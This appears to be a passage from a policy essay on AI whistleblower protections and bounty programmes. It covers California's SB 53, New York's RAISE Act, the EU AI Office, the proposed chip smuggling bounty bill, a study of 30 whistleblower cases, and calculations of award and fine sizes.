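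People can go public without revealing anything hazardous. The open letter that Kokotajlo and others signed in 2024, for example, did not explain how to defeat a safeguard. Public warnings can also achieve things that a confidential report probably can't. In September 2026, three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's interviews with people familiar with the talks, who said the bill was motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. If a bounty had persuaded Coxon to report privately instead, the senators might never have heard the warning.

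### Where an employee can lawfully send a report

Whistleblower laws protect only certain reports to certain recipients. An employee who picks the wrong recipient may lose protection even if the report is true.

| Channel | What the law protects | Who can receive the report | Going public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and general law | Violations of law; for some safety staff, catastrophic risks that break no law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to act; other agencies for violations | Not protected | In force |
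| New York, general law | Violations of law and dangers to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies, including the attorney general | Not protected | In force; new AI safety duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law, serious dangers the employer handles badly, and security lapses | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and colleagues able to act | Not protected | Proposed |
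| EU AI Office | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office | Protected in limited cases | Open since November 2025; legal protection since August 2026 |

SB 53 gives its widest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the lab has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

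*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough for an employee's report to be protected. The employee therefore has to estimate precisely how many people could die in an event that has never happened.

Reporting a violation is simpler because any employee can report that a large developer has failed to follow its own published safety framework. A researcher who knows that the developer skipped a test promised in its framework would therefore be protected. According to LawAI, contractors and outside evaluators would not be protected, even though evaluators may know the hazardous material best.

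California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public, but SB 53 doesn't name it among the recipients to whom covered employees can safely report a danger that breaks no law. Reporting to the attorney general would be safer for them.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and can protect reports of a significant danger to even one person. But it generally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Like the vehicle safety programme, it therefore encourages internal reporting.

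In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November James set up an AI unit that will enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

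The proposed federal law, a US Senate bill, deals with theft most directly. It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An employee could report such a lapse to any member of Congress, which gives employees who distrust the regulator an alternative. But Congress has 535 voting members, each with staff, and the bill creates no secure office to receive these reports. Sayidali and colleagues described the bill as still a proposal in August 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

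In Europe, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch. Ganz advised on the creation of the AI Office's reporting channel and Koch contributed expertise, so both have an interest in it.

The Directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but European law probably wouldn't help much if an American lab dismissed her.

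### Legal immunity, court seals and secure intake

Without a legal exception, an employee who gives the government a trade secret could face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

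When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 still forbids a lab from punishing a covered employee who reports it to the attorney general, but the federal immunity would not clearly cover trade secrets in the report. Ganz and Koch recommend extending immunity from civil and criminal liability to every protected disclosure.

Immunity also doesn't keep the information safe. An employee may be allowed to email a weapons test file to a lawyer whose computer has no special protection. An AI programme could tell employees to describe the file to their lawyer instead of sending it, and let a specialist official collect it.

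Qui tam suits have a further safeguard because the whistleblower files the complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the defendant for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The seal is mainly meant to avoid alerting the defendant, and it is temporary. Thomas's complaint against Duke, for example, is now public. Hazardous details should therefore never go in the complaint itself.

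Government channels vary in how well they protect the reports they receive. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about labs' internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law, though officials can pass them on. From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

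New York will also exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. The state's incident form will require only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the date and a few other facts, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California's form does the same. A short form is a simple safeguard because it doesn't encourage people to attach everything they have.

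LawAI recommends that any federal law include a formal reporting channel, ideally run by an agency experienced in handling AI security information, possibly the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies would have less reason to fear for their secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made through that channel. But employees who distrusted the agency would then have no other protected way to report, and some might go to the press. A better compromise would protect reports to several authorities but require each authority to send hazardous material to the same secure office.

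Such an office would also need staff who understand the reports. Ganz and Koch recommend technical expertise, confidential handling and deadlines for replying. They argue that an employee who expects no response is unlikely to report.

### Whether the law should protect employees who go public

AIWI, the group Koch founded, gave conflicting advice on protecting public disclosure in July 2026. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects it when a danger is urgent or officials persistently ignore wrongdoing. They advise against putting this protection in American law because it would be unprecedented there, an objection unrelated to hazardous information.

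In the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, asked Congress to add such a protection to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would apply if earlier reports had produced no adequate action, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They argue that people must otherwise choose between channels that may not work and losing all protection.

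Their proposal excludes classified information, but that would probably miss most of the hazardous details at AI labs. The government classifies its own secrets, so a private lab's test results are usually unclassified, however dangerous they are. LawAI warns that protecting the public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting a public warning only if the employee took reasonable care to leave out hazardous details. An employee would then be protected for saying that the lab released a model without its promised weapons test, but not for publishing the test questions.

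An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious can also ask for advice before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The employee and AIWI choose the experts together. A researcher might ask whether labs ever have a good reason to release a model before finishing a promised test. The answer could prevent a mistaken report, although an expert who doesn't know the details can't say whether the researcher's lab had one.

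### The same report with and without the test

Suppose a researcher reports that her lab skipped a test of a dangerous capability. She might include the test itself:

> The lab released its new model on 3 March without running the biological-weapons test it promised in section 4 of its published framework. The release checklist of 27 February marks the test as complete, but the evaluation logs show no full run. I have attached the test's 200 questions, the correct answers, and the model's replies to 30 of the questions in a trial run.

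Or she might say only where it is:

> The lab released its new model on 3 March without running the biological-weapons test it promised in section 4 of its published framework. The release checklist of 27 February marks the test as complete, but the evaluation logs show no full run. The questions and trial results are in the evaluation team's restricted folder. The reporter has not copied them because they could help someone make a weapon.

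An investigator can use the framework, the checklist and the logs to determine whether the lab broke its promise, and none of them helps anyone make a weapon. Leaving the hazardous details out of the report therefore removes almost nothing the investigator needs.

The investigator loses more if the lab replies that it ran a different test of the same thing, because someone then has to compare the two sets of questions. The report's urgency is also harder to judge without the 30 trial answers, which might show that the model is already dangerous. An expert could read both tests at the lab, which would keep the material there but might take days or weeks. That delay could matter a great deal if the model had not yet been released. The researcher could offer to show the trial results through a secure channel if the agency asks for them.

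The lab might also alter or delete the file, and a copy would have proved what it contained. The researcher can partly replace that proof with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long test from its hash. If the lab later hands over a file with the same hash, the investigator knows it is the one the researcher saw. A different hash shows the file has changed, but not who changed it or why, and a hash can't bring back a deleted file.

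Leaving out the test doesn't guarantee the researcher's safety. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says he had removed sensitive material from the documents he shared. The omission could also cost her money. If the shorter report lowered the chance of a sanction from 25 to 22 per cent, she would lose an average of $90,000 on a possible $3 million award.

A bounty programme could remove most of that penalty by crediting her with any evidence that investigators obtain because she told them where to look. The SEC does something similar when it credits employees with what their company's own investigation reveals. The programme could also reduce the award of anyone who sends hazardous material that nobody asked for, provided it tells employees this before they report.

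## Two AI reward proposals: chip smuggling and an AI whistleblower office

Evidence that a lab skipped a weapons test can itself be dangerous, but evidence of chip smuggling is mostly invoices and shipping records, which an employee can give the government without helping anyone build a weapon. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report illegal exports, including exports of advanced AI chips to China. Beri and Baker propose a broader office that would receive, investigate and reward reports about the whole AI industry, and they name chip smuggling as one possible subject.

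### What the chip bill offers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls. Under the Act, it could pay a reporter between 10 and 30 per cent of the fine it collects. The House version, as introduced, covered only fines above $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The version the Senate passed has no such threshold, so a $400,000 fine could earn a reporter between $40,000 and $120,000. This should bring in reports of smaller violations and give people one less reason to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it. BIS could still decline to pay anything, as the vehicle safety regulator can.

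The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed the bill on 20 May (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate vote was unanimous, according to Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill then went to the House's desk to await action. In July, Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three other chip bills as likely additions to the Senate's annual defence bill, but not this one. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it, alone or as part of another bill, before the current term ends in January 2027.

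Almost anyone could claim an award, including people who are not American citizens. That matters because most export violations happen abroad, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which supports the bill. The bill excludes federal employees who are doing their jobs and people on US sanctions or export blacklists. It also defines whistleblowers as individuals, so companies could not claim awards. For example, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei chip and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made it, apparently in breach of US controls. The firm could not have claimed an award for this, though its staff perhaps could.

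The Act does little to encourage internal reporting. Ordinary staff don't have to tell their employer first, and they gain nothing by doing so. BIS would set the award percentage by the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of the information. The SEC can treat a claim as made on the date of an earlier internal report, but the Act has no such rule, so someone who waits four months for the compliance office to act could lose the award to a colleague who goes to BIS sooner. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) responds to the concern that staff will bypass internal reporting by pointing to the SEC's incentives for it, but the Senate's text doesn't include them.

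The Act's ban on retaliation may also repeat a flaw in Dodd-Frank. The ban covers a whistleblower who reports a violation to the employer, but the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. A court could well read that definition as literally as the Supreme Court read Dodd-Frank's in *Digital Realty*, which would again give employees a reason to report to the government immediately.

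The Act limits awards for compliance and audit staff much as the SEC does, with the same 120-day wait. One exception lets them claim sooner if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That standard suits securities fraud, but smuggled chips can harm national security without costing anyone money. A compliance officer who sees a suspicious shipment due to leave tomorrow might have to choose between giving a timely warning and receiving an award. An AI safety law that borrowed this wording would need to also cover physical harm.

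### How BIS would screen reports

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, would have to open a formal investigation and update the reporter at least every 90 days. If BIS received 3,000 reports a year, a ninth of the SEC's total, and took the full 60 days on each, it would have almost 500 under review at any time. In June 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. BIS has since received more money for agents, but busy officials who must investigate every credible report may be tempted to call fewer reports credible.

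To receive an award, a person would have to have submitted the information under penalty of perjury. BIS could also ban people from reporting if it had found several of their reports not credible. This is much stronger than the SEC's bar, which doesn't cover frivolous tips. But the Act sets no specific threshold for the number of bad reports and doesn't require bad faith, so BIS could shut out a person who had made honest mistakes and later saw a real violation. Someone determined to keep filing bad reports might get around the ban by reporting anonymously, which the Act allows even without a lawyer.

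### Why smuggling suits a bounty

Export law defines the violation fairly clearly, as sending a controlled product to a forbidden buyer or country without a licence. Contracts, customs forms and bank transfers can show what moved and who paid. Smugglers use front companies to hide the real buyer, so BIS and the exporter can't always see where chips end up, and an insider who can see this is very valuable. Grunewald adds that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about the violation. An employee who saw the company's emails about the sale can provide that evidence.

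BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of $100 million in chips could bring a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine for its violation, and IAPS calculates that whoever exposed it could have earned $300 million. That assumes the maximum share and an exceptional fine. According to IAPS, the median annual total of export penalties across all companies has been $29 million since 2011.

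The Act also covers attempted violations, so a report that prevents harm can earn an award. BIS could fine a company whose shipment never left port and pay the person who reported it. But awards come only from fines, so if a tip led officials to seize the chips and fine nobody, the reporter would get nothing.

The weak point is collecting the fines. Many smugglers work through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets and could not pay a large fine anyway, so their employees would have little financial reason to report. Some still do. Singapore's arrest of three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million followed an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

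People might also stage violations so they can report them. Grunewald replies that this rarely makes sense, because conspirators who pay a $10 million fine would get back at most $3 million in rewards. Staging a violation could work only if someone else paid the fine, such as when an employee causes the employer to break the rules. Grunewald knows of no example from other programmes, which is reassuring, though a successful scheme would be hard to detect.

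The Act has no express rule against paying someone who planned a violation. It does bar awards for information obtained through a crime, but the exceptions for compliance staff also apply to that rule, which IAPS thinks may be too broad. On a literal reading, someone could hack into a company's files, tell a supervisor, wait 120 days and claim an award. A file stolen from an AI lab might contain a weapons test, so a safety bounty should not copy this provision.

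### Whether a neglected safety risk has the same features

Much depends on whether the lab broke a rule.

| | Smuggled chips | A promised test that the lab skipped | A lawful danger that the lab ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Export licence requirements | The lab's published framework, where a law enforces it | None |
| Proof | Contracts, shipping and payment records | Test logs | Expert judgement |
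| Largest fine | Twice the value of the deal | $1 million for a first violation in California or New York | None |
| Chance of collecting it | Poor for small foreign resellers | Good for a rich American lab | Nothing to collect |
| Danger in the evidence | Usually low | Low for the logs, high for the test itself | Often high |

Skipping a test resembles smuggling in most respects, and the fine should be easier to collect. The main difference is that a smuggler's maximum fine rises with the value of the deal, while a lab that skips a test in California faces the same maximum whether the model earns it $5 million or $5 billion.

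A danger that breaks no law has none of the features that make smuggling suitable for rewards. Legislators could add some of those features by requiring labs to run particular tests or report particular results, but only for dangers they have thought of.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. For their own paper, they drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 facts about it.

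In the other four cases (13 per cent), it was unclear whether the person had a moral motive. Since nobody in the sample clearly lacked one, the sample can't show whether having a moral motive makes a person more likely to report.

In the eight cases with a financial motive (27 per cent), five people hoped for money from outside their organisation, such as a legal award, and five expected some benefit from their own organisation, as an auditor might after uncovering a fraud. Two people had both motives. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted for money alone.

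The sample contains little evidence about bounties, because only three people in it tried to get one. Four had a legal route to payment, but John Barnett filed a claim for retaliation, which is compensation rather than a bounty. The other three, Peter Rost, Walter Tamosaitis and David Franklin, used the False Claims Act, and Rost did not succeed. Beri and Baker argue, reasonably, that financial motives would have been more common if more people had been able to earn something. But three attempts can't show that bounties work. To argue that they do, Beri and Baker rely on Wallmeier's review of experiments, Givati's theory and the SEC's record.

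At least 25 of the 30 whistleblowers made their last report to an outsider, but only 15 had begun with one, so at least ten switched from internal to external reporting. Few of them could have hoped for an award, so they usually had another reason for going outside. In 12 cases, Beri and Baker found that the whistleblower had doubted anyone would act on a report.

False reports that fail may not weaken compliance, but somebody still has to read them. Beri and Baker therefore want the AI office to have more staff than the SEC's programme, which critics say has 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. On crowding out, they think the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. The experiments with large rewards support this view better than Fiorin's study of Afghan officials does.

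A sample of successful whistleblowers can't show what would have persuaded the people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected facts about the whistleblowers' colleagues to address this, but the data were too sparse and imprecise to publish. The whistleblowers' organisations also differ from AI labs. The median one had about 38,000 employees, 43 per cent of cases involved governments and a fifth concerned intelligence work. Even if the cases were typical, with a sample of 30 the true share of whistleblowers with a financial motive could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent, and the share who reported externally first anywhere from a third to two thirds.

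The case for AI bounties also comes from a small circle. Grunewald works at IAPS, and both Grunewald and AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave Beri and Baker feedback on their paper. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

### How large the fine would have to be

Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive more than 10 to 30 per cent if fines are too small to make up for the careers they risk. How much more depends on the numbers. On average, a report earns *s* × *F* × *p*, where *s* is the reporter's share, *F* the fine and *p* the chance that the report succeeds. For an employee who would lose $2 million of equity by reporting, roughly what Kokotajlo risked, the report breaks even when

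*F* = $2 million ÷ (*s* × *p*).

| Chance of success | Fine needed at a 10% share | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $20 million | $10 million | $6.7 million |
| One in two | $40 million | $20 million | $13.3 million |
| One in four | $80 million | $40 million | $26.7 million |
| One in ten | $200 million | $100 million | $66.7 million |

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A 20 per cent share of that is $200,000, and a one-in-four chance of receiving it has an expected value of $50,000. Raising the share can't solve the problem, because even the entire fine would be only half of what the employee stood to lose. Beri and Baker would also keep the award below the fine, since a lab and a reporter could otherwise arrange a violation and split the profit. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million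 for each later one.

To reach $40 million, California would need to prove 40 separate violations and New York 14, all at the maximum penalty. A lab that skipped one test has probably not committed so many violations, although a regulator might be able to count each false statement about the test as a separate one. The draft federal bill, with fines of up to $1 million a day, could reach $40 million in 40 days. Under export law, a single illegal sale worth $20 million would be enough. That is 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $25,000 each, the price implied by Grunewald's figures.

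The table assumes that an employee who reports is certain to lose the equity. If the chance of losing it were 60 per cent, the expected loss would be $1.2 million, and the fine needed at a 20 per cent share and a one-in-four chance would fall from $40 million to $24 million.

It also values a gamble at its average payout, which few people would do with most of their wealth at stake. Kokotajlo's equity made up about 85 per cent of the family's net worth, so the total was about $2.35 million. Economists often model caution by assuming that halving a person's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. On that assumption, someone in this position who was sure to lose the equity would need a one-in-four chance of about $700 million to make reporting worthwhile. Real engineers also have future salaries, so the figure would be much lower for them. But a small chance of a fortune is a poor way to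 reassure a cautious person, and a bounty may appeal most to employees who have little equity to lose.

### Alternatives to a share of the fine

A government could pay a fixed prize, say $1 million, for any report that exposed a serious danger, whether or not the lab had broken a law. It could also pay for an internal report that led the lab to fix the problem, which would ease the fear that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal reporting. A percentage of the fine can't do this, because a problem that the lab fixes early usually leads to no fine. A fixed prize also wouldn't grow while the employee waited to report.

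Team prizes might also do less damage to trust. The chip bill splits an award equally among people who report jointly, so each has a reason to leave the others out. A government could instead pay every member of a team that reported together, up to some limit. But fixed prizes would probably make weak reports more common, since officials would have no legal standard for judging which reports were serious. Reporters might also include hazardous details to make their case more striking. Taxpayers or a levy on the labs would have to fund the prizes, since there would be no fine to draw on.

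**Compensation for lost equity.** If employees lose shares because they made a report, the lab or a public fund could pay them what the shares were worth on the day of the report. Employees would not profit, so they would have little reason to invent a violation or race a colleague to the regulator. This should ease concerns about poor claims and trust. It also wouldn't reward anyone for attaching a dangerous file. Covering internal reports on the same terms would ease the concern that employees will bypass internal channels.

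An employee would still have to show that the loss resulted from the report. Legislators could have the law presume this for anyone dismissed within a year of making a report that officials found credible. Someone who expected to be dismissed for other reasons might then file a report to save $2 million of shares, so officials would have to check credibility carefully. A cautious employee would value near-certain compensation of $2 million much more than a one-in-four chance of $8 million, though the average is the same.

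**Legal defence grants** could pay a lawyer by the hour, up to a limit, whether or not the report led to a fine. The lawyer could then afford to take cases that a lawyer working for a share of the award would turn down, such as those about a danger that breaks no law or a start-up with no money. A lawyer with no stake in the outcome would also have less reason to encourage a weak claim or include hazardous details. Beri and Baker recommend a related service, which would advise employees on whether they had reasonable grounds to report.

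Grants would have little effect on whether employees bypass internal reporting, although the lawyer could help a client raise a problem internally. They should barely damage trust, because the employee has no reward to win. But a grant of $100,000 would persuade few people to give up $2 million.

Legislators could keep percentage awards but limit them to a short list of defined offences, such as falsifying a test record, missing the deadline for reporting an incident or releasing a model without a legally required test. Officials could check most of these claims against the lab's records, which would reduce concern about poor claims. Investigators would also have less need to see the test itself, because they could use records that would rarely contain hazardous details.

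A precise list would also help colleagues trust each other, because engineers could admit ordinary mistakes knowing that nobody could collect a bounty for reporting them. It would not discourage employees from bypassing internal reporting unless it came with the SEC's credit for internal reports. It also would not help an employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example unless it covered the lab's misleading account of its tests.
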